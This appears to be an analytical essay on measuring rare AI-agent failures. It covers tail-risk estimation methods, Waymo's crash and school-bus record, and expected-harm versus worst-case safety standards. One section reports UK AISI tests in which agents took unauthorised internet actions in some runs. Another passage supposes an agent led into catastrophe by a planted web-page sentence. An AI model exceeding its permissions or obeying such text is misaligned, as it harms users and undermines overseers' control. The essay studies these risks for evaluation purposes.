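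If a model scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function, which nobody knows how to reverse, searching for an input that produces a particular output would take longer than anyone could wait. But it is easy to estimate how often that output occurs, because the hash function's outputs behave as if they were random. If a hash has 256 binary digits, the chance of any particular one is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

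Their experiments used three very small language models and eight ways of generating random text, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. The task was to estimate how often a given word, or part of a word, would be the model's top choice to come next. The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random texts per source to find the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

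Two of the methods used importance sampling to find texts that made the target word more likely. One adjusted every position in the text separately. The other changed one word at a time, so it could pick up combinations of words that matter only together. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary texts. The better of them works as follows:

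1. Run the model on n random texts and record its internal state just before it chooses the next word.
2. Split each state into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target word and one containing everything else, so that the two parts are uncorrelated.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which turns n real states into n² artificial ones.
4. Count the share of artificial states that would produce the target word.

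With 65,536 real states, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to see events that never happened in the sample. The method's weakness is that step 3 treats the two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated. If one part is extreme mainly when the other is too, mixing them at random gives the wrong number of extreme combinations.

Importance sampling did best overall, and the recombination method came second. The fourth method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target word and its strongest competitor, was barely better than guessing the same probability every time. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other words. They did this partly because an estimate of zero has an infinite error on their measure. An evaluator in practice couldn't make this adjustment, because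 they wouldn't know any true probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without that adjustment and added a new method, which applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal states. At each level, it keeps the states that come closest to producing the target word and makes altered copies of them. The importance-sampling methods often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest words. The recombination method never did, but it overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest words. The new method was closer to the true values on average, though its errors varied more from word to word.

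The best method therefore depends on whether overestimates or underestimates do more harm. When the two counted about equally, the new method performed best on two of the three models and tied with the recombination method on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate. For a catastrophic failure, a tenfold overestimate may lead to unnecessary caution, while a tenfold underestimate may lead to a release that shouldn't happen.

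The new method has its own version of the glass-wall problem. It draws internal states from a statistical model fitted to ordinary ones, and when that model makes extreme states too rare, the estimate is far too low. The clearest example was random strings of hexadecimal characters. Any of these methods would be even harder to apply to a maze agent, because its failure depends on hundreds of actions and the observations that follow them, not on one internal state just before one word.

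## Comparing rare failures with human rates in real use

An agent's failure probability is hard to judge until we know how often people fail at the same job, and for most jobs nobody has counted the failures. Driving is an exception because American police record crashes, states estimate how far people drive, and since 2021 federal rules have required companies to report crashes involving their automated cars.

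The best evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. According to Collision Repair Mag, no other operator has published enough mileage for a direct comparison with human drivers.

### Making the crashes comparable

Robotaxi operators must report any contact that allegedly caused damage or injury, however slight, while human crashes usually enter the records only when police file a report. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's velocity changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Few drivers would call the police about a bump like that, so comparing all reported crashes would make robotaxis look much worse than they are. It is fairer to compare only crashes serious enough to appear in both sets of records, such as those that injure someone or set off an airbag.

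The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore divides the police-recorded human injury-crash rate by 0.68. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer on those two measures.

The human rate also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the one to compare with a robotaxi company's, because the company divides its own cars' crashes by its own cars' miles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An evaluator who used the first number would make robotaxis look about 1.8 times as dangerous,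 relative to people, as they are.

Human crash rates also vary by location. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If the evaluator used one average for both cities, a company could improve its results by moving cars to Phoenix. Waymo's benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It doesn't adjust for time of day, because the public mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison is unfair to whichever side does more of its driving then.

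### Waymo's figures

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million driverless miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the main results as 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, driven up to June 2026:

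| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and avoided crashes that Waymo reports. Waymo shows its own intervals only in charts, so the intervals here come from a standard calculation for rare events that treats the human rate as exact. They don't include uncertainty about unreported crashes, which could matter more. Without the 32% correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

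Waymo's fleet has driven enough miles to show a large reduction in serious injuries overall, but not enough to show one in every city. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Atlanta after 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about two serious crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would still have a 15% chance of having none. An earlier update from Waymo (2026) covered 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, over which human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 such crashes.

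Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference in death rates. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths and a car that stays the same throughout. The "serious injury or death" row doesn't show how deaths alone compare, since serious injuries could fall more than deaths.

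The reduction also varies by type of crash. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The gap is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, where human drivers would have had 169 and Waymo had 88.

One objection to these comparisons is that Waymo's cars are newer than most people's. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo addressed this by adding a benchmark of recent cars with modern driver-assistance features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars, so newer cars explain very little of the difference.

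### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of human and robotaxi crashes from 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, took the human crashes from state police databases and the robotaxi crashes from federal reports. They then had to decide which robotaxi crashes a human driver would have reported to the police. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that they reviewed 736 crashes from all operators and judged that 22% met that standard.

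Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. People had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, or about 203 per 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a 68% reduction, and the same standard calculation puts the 95% interval at roughly 60% to 76%. The result depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report, but they would have had to miss more than two-thirds of Waymo's reportable crashes for its true rate to be as high as the human one.

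For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. This agreement is good evidence that Waymo's choice of method didn't produce the result, but weaker evidence that the underlying records are complete, because IIHS relied on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage.

Results for individual cities depend heavily on which crashes are counted. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The periods and benchmarks also differ, but a car could plausibly avoid most serious crashes while still having many minor ones. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. This difference is almost meaningless because its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, enough for about two crashes at the average human rate.

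The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS study. The study excluded freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can get hurt.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang 2026, a preprint) found that about 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% overall, but in 44% of those where the robotaxi had a passenger. The figure for human-driven cars was 66%. If we raise Waymo's injury rate by the same ratio, 44 to 28, its reduction relative to human drivers falls from 82% to about 72%. If we also remove the correction for unreported human crashes, it falls to about 59%.

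This adjustment is rough because Jang's figures come from 167 crashes involving several companies, and trips with passengers may take different routes from empty ones. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. The reply is convincing about how often crashes happen, but some of the remaining crashes would still do more harm with passengers aboard.

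Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The automated cars' lower ratio may help explain why Waymo has reduced front-to-rear crashes less than other types, since a driver can do little about being hit from behind. But robotaxis may cause some of those crashes if they brake unexpectedly.

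### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop, during a period when the company was reporting that they had far fewer crashes than human drivers.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the federal investigation began on 17 October 2025, after media reports of one incident. A Waymo car had approached a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car drove across the front of the bus, close to children getting off, then turned left around the bus and continued down the road.

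Waymo explained a related fault in a filing that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its software not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its stop arm was still out, because the software treated the cars as blocking the bus. The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. It updated every car between 5 and 17 November.

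The violations continued after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that by late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 violations and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since the previous May. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four after the update. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and the company refused.

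At least one of the later violations had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January. It prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the September fault could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped properly and then acted on the assistant's wrong answer.

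In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, so the recall didn't end the problem. Later changes may have ended it. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026. However, a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, as happened in the event that Waymo later identified as the first caused by the September fault.

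### How often is that, compared with people?

We can't calculate a failure rate from the number of violations because we don't know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many each car had encountered. Waymo has said publicly only that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, and that it is confident they do so better than people.

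People often break this rule. Waymo's safety chief told CBS News that human drivers in Austin once committed more than 10,000 violations a year, although the school district had since reduced that number. Five other vehicles passed the bus in the January incident, four of them before the Waymo car.

If human drivers in Austin committed 5,000 violations in the half-year in which Waymo had about 24, Waymo's share of the total would be about 0.5%. Its cars would then have obeyed the rule more often than people did only if they made up more than 0.5% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Cameras on the buses film both kinds of driver, so the two counts of violations should be fairly comparable, but someone would also have to count the vehicles that stopped to work out Waymo's share of the traffic.

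### A low crash rate with a repeated failure

The bus violations in Waymo's recall added nothing to its crash rate, since none caused a collision. Even if some had injured people, the average could have stayed well below the human one. Suppose robotaxis met a stopped bus once every 1,000 miles and always drove past it, and one pass in 1,000 injured a child. That would add one injury crash per million miles and raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 1.67. This is still less than half the human rate of 3.77, even though the robotaxis would fail every time in one dangerous situation.

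Waymo's advantage at intersections is large enough by itself to hide a serious weakness elsewhere. To detect the weakness, an evaluator has to count encounters with stopped buses separately and record violations as well as crashes.

A fault in shared software also spreads more widely than one person's bad habit. A driver who starts ignoring school bus stop arms doesn't make other drivers ignore them, whereas Waymo's September release gave thousands of cars that tendency within weeks. But the company could change all of them again in 12 days, which no campaign to improve human driving could do.

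An average can also exclude a repeated failure entirely. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo halted freeway driving nationwide and filed a recall. It reported no collisions or injuries in closed freeway lanes. NHTSA had warned in an earlier recall notice that the software might enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed. These freeway failures could not have affected Waymo's published comparison with human drivers, because it covers only surface streets.

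### Computer-using agents have no such record

Agents that work on computers have no equivalent of police reports or annual mileage. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents took 19 actions on the internet without permission, in 10 of 122 test runs. That is 8% of runs, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 15%. The calculation has to use runs rather than actions because several actions in one run may follow from a single bad decision.

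That 8% was measured with safeguards switched off, so it can't be used as the rate for ordinary use. Testing this way is useful because it shows what a model might do if its safeguards failed. If safeguards would normally block nine out of ten of the runs in which an agent oversteps, the rate would fall from 8% to 0.8%. If only one ordinary task in 50 also gave the agent the same opportunity, the rate would be about 0.016%, or one task in 6,000. Both assumptions are invented, and an evaluator would need real values before quoting a rate for ordinary use. Safeguards can also change what an agent tries next, so the true rate might not be a simple product of these numbers.

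There doesn't appear to be a human rate for comparison either. Employees sometimes use systems without permission or send files to the wrong place, but their employers may never notice, and few employers publish how many tasks their staff completed without such incidents. Most studies of employee misconduct would also mix deliberate abuse with honest mistakes.

A company could collect better data by giving staff and agents the same kinds of request, with the same permissions and logging. Reviewers who don't know which logs came from agents could then count unauthorised actions per 1,000 requests. If people took an unauthorised action once in 5,000 requests, the comparison would need many thousands of requests on each side. It would still cover only that company's work, but it would be better evidence of whether agents match people than a test with safeguards switched off and no human participants.

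### Legal standards based on a human driver

Some driving laws compare automated vehicles with a better-than-average driver. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that their use makes roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be.

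The first aim is stricter than it may sound, because the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Suppose careful drivers cover 80% of all miles, and other drivers crash six times as often per mile. The average crash rate is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 times the careful drivers' rate. An automated car that crashes 30% less than average would improve road safety, but it would crash 40% more than careful drivers. Under these assumptions, a car with Waymo's 82% reduction would have a crash rate well below both the average and the careful drivers' rate.

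How the first aim applies to a repeated failure is less clear. A careful and competent driver stops for a school bus and waits, so a car that keeps driving past buses does worse than that driver in that situation. If "as safe as" refers to total harm, the car could still meet the standard by avoiding crashes elsewhere.

UN rules come closer to testing each situation. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that drive a car within its lane on motorways, prohibits the system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its guidance gives figures for how a competent and careful driver would respond. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 100 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 32 metres before the brakes begin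 to act. If this driver would have avoided the collision, the automated system should avoid it too, however well it performs in other situations. Broader UN rules for automated driving, which a working party approved in January 2026, also use a competent and careful driver as the standard. They require the manufacturer to provide a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and to monitor the system in use.

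The test in American recall law is whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and the law doesn't name a human driver as a benchmark. Before the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally and still decided to recall the software.

A standard based on careful drivers is also harder to check against crash records. Waymo notes that nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and watching the road, so no crash rate can be calculated for that driving. Companies can instead simulate what a careful driver would have done in a particular incident. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and she had minor injuries. According to Blad, Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that a fully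 attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14.

Waymo's estimate may be right about reaction times but leave out part of what makes a driver careful. It is for a driver in "this same situation", apparently one already travelling at the same speed when the child appeared. A careful person might have slowed down earlier, on seeing children, a crossing guard and a double-parked car outside a school. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in school zones, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

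## Deciding between average harm and worst-case limits

An agent can have fewer accidents than people and still cause more disasters. Whether it is good enough then depends on the standard that the evaluator or regulator applies. Let pₖ be the probability of a failure of class k, such as a scratch or a death, and Cₖ its cost. Expected harm per episode is

H = the sum of Cₖ × pₖ over all classes.

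With Lₖ as the highest acceptable probability for class k, f(x) as the chance of failure in situation x, and A as a stated set of situations, three standards are possible:

| Standard | Requirement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expected harm | H is lower for the agent than for people | Failure rates for both at every level of severity, and a cost for each level |
| Maximum probability | pₖ is at most Lₖ for every severe class | An upper bound on the agent's rate in each severe class |
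| No failure in a set | f(x) = 0 for every x in A | A proof, or a test of every situation in A |

In 2017, a German government ethics commission adopted a version of the average-harm standard, saying that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving. Koopman and Widen (2024) report in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that the German car industry has followed this rule since. They consider the rule necessary but not sufficient, and want regulators to look at specific kinds of risk as well as the total.

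The second standard requires measuring the probability of catastrophe, which is the subject of the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The paper's example is an AI engineering assistant whose catastrophic outputs can be detected by a separate program. Developers can use this detector during training, but running it on every output after training would take too many resources. They therefore need to know how often the assistant would trigger it.

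In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano comes closest to defending the third. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He scores a learning method separately on its probability of catastrophe and its reward when no catastrophe occurs, so good performance can't make up for a catastrophe.

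Testing every situation is practical only for small sets. With 25 wall-or-gap choices, the generator can produce about 34 million mazes, which a simulator running 1,000 mazes a second could test in about nine hours. With 50 choices, testing every maze would take about 36,000 years. Even the nine-hour test can't establish the worst case for an agent that may behave differently on a second attempt at the same maze.

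### An agent that fails a third as often

Suppose a minor failure costs 1 unit and a catastrophe costs 10,000:

| | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Catastrophes | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected harm from minor failures | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Expected harm from catastrophes | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Expected harm per episode | 0.011 | 0.004 |

The agent fails a third as often as people but does almost three times as much harm. In a test of 3,000 episodes, the agent would probably appear less harmful than people, with about three minor failures compared with their nine. It has a 99.7% chance of completing such a test without a catastrophe.

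The comparison depends on the cost of a catastrophe, C. The agent's expected harm is 0.001 + C/1,000,000 and people's is 0.003 + C/10,000,000. They are equal when C is about 2,222:

| Cost of a catastrophe | Agent | People | Lower harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0011 | 0.0030 | Agent |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0031 | Agent |
| 2,222 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | Equal |
| 10,000 | 0.0110 | 0.0040 | People |
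| 100,000 | 0.1010 | 0.0130 | People |

Two people can agree about every failure rate and still disagree about whether to use the agent if one thinks a catastrophe is as bad as 1,000 minor failures and the other thinks it is as bad as 10,000.

Suppose the developer reduces the agent's catastrophe rate to 1 in 5 million. With a catastrophe weighted at 10,000, the agent's expected harm falls to 0.003, below people's. Over 100 million episodes, it would cause 200,000 fewer minor failures than people but 10 more catastrophes. The agent therefore meets the expected-harm standard but exceeds a maximum catastrophe probability set at the human rate.

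The expected-harm standard still requires measuring rare failures, which is difficult. If a catastrophe is assigned a harm of 10,000, the agent does less harm than people only if its catastrophe rate is below 3 in 10 million. Showing that by ordinary testing would take about 10 million episodes without a catastrophe, even if the evaluator knew every other number exactly.

### The case for deploying once average harm is lower

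*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND report, compares two policies for self-driving cars. One allows them on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not reduce deaths in the long term under any of the conditions the report explored, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

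RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the argument with two of the 500 scenarios:

| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than people | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The cars in the early scenario are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the others go on sale. Most of the difference in lives saved therefore comes from having many very safe cars on the road sooner. Cars that are only 10% safer have a small direct benefit. If they drove 5% of all miles, they would prevent 0.5% of road deaths, or about 200 a year at the 2024 American total of 39,345.

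The same reasoning could justify releasing self-driving cars that are slightly more dangerous than human drivers. Cars that were 10% more dangerous and drove 5% of miles would cause about 200 more deaths a year, but they could save far more lives later. Koopman and Widen recognise this long-term argument, but object that it exposes today's road users to extra risk for the benefit of future ones. Requiring cars to be safer than human drivers from the start is therefore an additional moral limit that doesn't follow from calculating total lives saved.

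The result also depends on how fast the cars improve and how fast people buy them. Users enter their own assumptions about both, and the model calculates the resulting deaths (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*). The 500 scenarios show that the conclusion holds under many assumptions, but they aren't 500 independent pieces of evidence.

The argument for early release depends on the assumption that self-driving cars improve mainly by driving more miles on public roads. *The Enemy of Good* concedes that waiting might cause few or no extra deaths if cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but calls this implausible. Waymo's low crash rate with a fleet of only a few thousand cars makes it seem less implausible. But those cars were carrying passengers on public roads, so their record supports a small early release more than keeping cars off the road.

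It would also be hard to tell when a car had become 10% safer than human drivers. By the formula from Kalra's earlier work with Paddock, it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to show that such a car has a lower death rate than they do. RAND acknowledges that no accepted method existed for deciding whether a car had reached a given level of safety.

Kalra thought self-driving cars would be safe enough to sell at a point probably somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her husband was the president and co-founder of Nuro, a self-driving company, and said this had no influence on the report.

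Airbags are a precedent for accepting some catastrophes in return for fewer deaths overall. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, cites estimates that frontal airbags had saved 50,457 American lives by 2017, while their deployment had killed 320 people by 2009. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, but the comparison is a good one. It also shows why specific failures matter even when the average is favourable, because manufacturers redesigned airbags to reduce the danger to people sitting out of position.

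### The case for worst-case limits

A system can reduce total harm and still distribute it in an unacceptable way. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve road deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. An evaluator could give those deaths more weight, but would first have to notice the pattern, which a single total doesn't show. Checking each severe failure against its own limit makes the pattern visible.

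There are several other reasons to plan for the worst, and *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people often confuse them. For learned agents, the main ones are adversaries, irreversible harm and identical copies.

An adversary can make a rare situation common, as players did after learning to trap KataGo's ring-shaped groups. Suppose the agent in the example causes a catastrophe whenever it reads a certain sentence on a web page, and that it naturally encounters this sentence in one episode in a million. If an attacker can make it encounter the sentence in one episode in 1,000, the expected harm from catastrophes rises from 0.01 to 10 per episode.

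Kohli and colleagues want developers to search for the worst-case input even when nobody is attacking, because some failures arise naturally when an agent doesn't generalise. They argue that even very small failure probabilities are unacceptable when one mistake could have large consequences. In *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2019), Kohli also explained why we learn more from a short test of a person than from one of a neural network. An interviewer can infer a lot from a few answers because people think in broadly similar ways. A network may label images very accurately and still label a slightly altered image of a school bus as an ostrich.

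That is a good reason to test agents more thoroughly than people, but it doesn't establish how low the probability of failure must be. A rate of one in a billion may be too high for a system that could kill thousands of people, and far lower than necessary for one that could only break a plate.

An average is useful only if there is time to learn from mistakes, so it matters whether harm can be reversed. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if the outcome never depends much on a small number of decisions and developers can retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. He thinks average performance is enough in these situations. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction, and recommend avoiding worst-case failures when a single action could be catastrophic.

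Christiano's formal version shows how much the stakes matter. Let ρ be the largest difference that one decision can make, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. His goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, to grow no faster than ρk√T. Ignoring a constant, the loss per decision is then

ρk/√T.

With ρ = 1 and k = 1,000, the bound is 0.01 after 10 billion decisions. With ρ = 10,000, it is still 100 after the same number of decisions, and reducing it to 0.01 would take 100 million times as many. Researchers can prove bounds like this for some simple kinds of model. Christiano thinks it is reasonable to expect them for neural networks too, but he has no proof.

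Decisions are low-stakes only if people also notice what is going wrong. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of tiny changes that nobody understands, even though no single decision does much damage.

### When every copy fails together

Koopman and Widen point out that putting the same software in every car lets the whole fleet learn from one car's experience, but also means that one fault can affect every car. Their examples are a defective update, a power cut that turns off traffic lights, and an overloaded mobile network. Human drivers wouldn't all respond to a power cut in the same way.

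Suppose each of 3,000 cars has a one-in-a-million chance of a severe crash on any day. The fleet then averages 0.003 severe crashes a day. If the crashes are independent, two or more will happen on the same day about once in 600 years. Now suppose all the crashes come from a shared fault that appears on one day in a million and makes every car crash. The average is still 0.003 a day, but on any given day either no cars crash or all 3,000 do.

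Expected harm is the same in both cases if 3,000 crashes on one day are exactly 3,000 times as bad as one. They would probably be worse than that, because hospitals couldn't treat everyone. An evaluator can account for this, but only by estimating the harm of the whole event instead of adding up the crashes one by one.

Shared faults also make the evidence much weaker. A year without a severe crash gives the fleet of 3,000 cars about 1.1 million crash-free car-days. If crashes are independent, the 95% upper bound on the severe crash rate is about 1 in 365,000 per car-day. For a fault that affects every car at once, the fleet has only 365 days of evidence, and the bound is about 1 in 122 per day. Adding another 3,000 cars would double the evidence about independent crashes but not about the shared fault, and it would double the damage if that fault appeared.

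### Replies to the worst-case argument

People have terrible worst cases too. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* notes that the general driving population includes drunk drivers, texting drivers and seventeen-year-olds with learner's permits. Nobody could get a driving licence if applicants had to prove they would never fall asleep at the wheel.

This is a strong objection to requiring agents never to fail, but a weaker one to limiting specific failures. We already impose such limits on people. For example, a driver with no previous offences can lose their licence for driving drunk, however much good their other journeys do. Human errors aren't completely independent either, since ice or a holiday weekend can cause many crashes at once.

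A no-failure standard may also be impossible to meet. Christiano assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. A commenter on *Learning with catastrophes* objected that this can't be true if the environment can do anything and we judge only by outcomes. For example, someone could jump from a bridge onto a car whose driver had done nothing wrong. The standard therefore has to restrict the environment or judge the agent's decisions. Christiano already moves towards both by counting an episode as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and we could reasonably expect it to handle what it observed.

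This makes the standard possible in principle, but someone must still judge which decisions are terrible. Christiano suggests that people could judge the decisions of weak systems. A more capable agent might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless, so the judge would need help from other AI systems and have to be more competent than the agent.

Delay can lead to deaths, as *The Enemy of Good* argues, but only if the agent does less harm. For the improved agent, with an expected harm of 0.003, waiting another 100 million episodes adds 100,000 units of harm, as much as ten catastrophes. For the original agent, waiting avoids 700,000 units. A test of ordinary length can't distinguish the two agents, because they differ only in how often they have a catastrophe. An argument against delay therefore first needs good evidence about rare failures.

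### Choosing a standard

These arguments apply to different agents to different degrees, and one agent may need different standards for different failures. An evaluator can decide which to use in five steps:

1. **Severity.** List the possible failures and give each a range of costs. If the agent does less expected harm across the whole range, and no failure would be catastrophic, the expected-harm standard is enough.
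2. **Reversibility.** Estimate how many episodes will pass before someone notices a fault and corrects it everywhere. If the damage in that time would be tolerable and repairable, expected harm is still enough. Otherwise, set a maximum probability.
3. **Adversaries.** If anyone could gain from a failure, assume that it will happen as often as an attacker can arrange it. A low natural frequency is not a defence.
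4. **Copies.** Treat a fault that could affect every copy as a single event with a single large cost. Releasing each update to a few copies first limits that cost.
5. **Supervision.** Give credit for human oversight only at the rate at which supervisors actually prevent harm. If they stop 90% of the original agent's catastrophes, its expected harm falls from 0.011 to 0.002, half the human figure. That rate has to come from a test, because supervisors also make mistakes, like the remote assistant who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

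To set a maximum probability, the operator can start from the total risk it will accept. If it plans 100 million episodes and will accept a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, the limit is 1 in 10 billion per episode. Demonstrating by ordinary testing that an agent meets this limit would take 30 billion episodes. When nobody can collect that much evidence, limiting what the agent can do is usually the better solution.

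For example, an agent that pays invoices is a target for fraud, its payments may be hard to recover, and thousands of companies may use identical copies. Trying to prove that its neural network never approves a fake invoice would be hopeless. But the bank can use a short conventional program, outside the agent's control, to refuse any payment above £500 and any total above £2,000 a day. Engineers can check that program for every possible amount, so it can meet the no-failure standard. The operator can then set a maximum probability for a fault that makes every copy pay the same fraudster, and use expected harm to compare the agent's smaller mistakes with those of human clerks.
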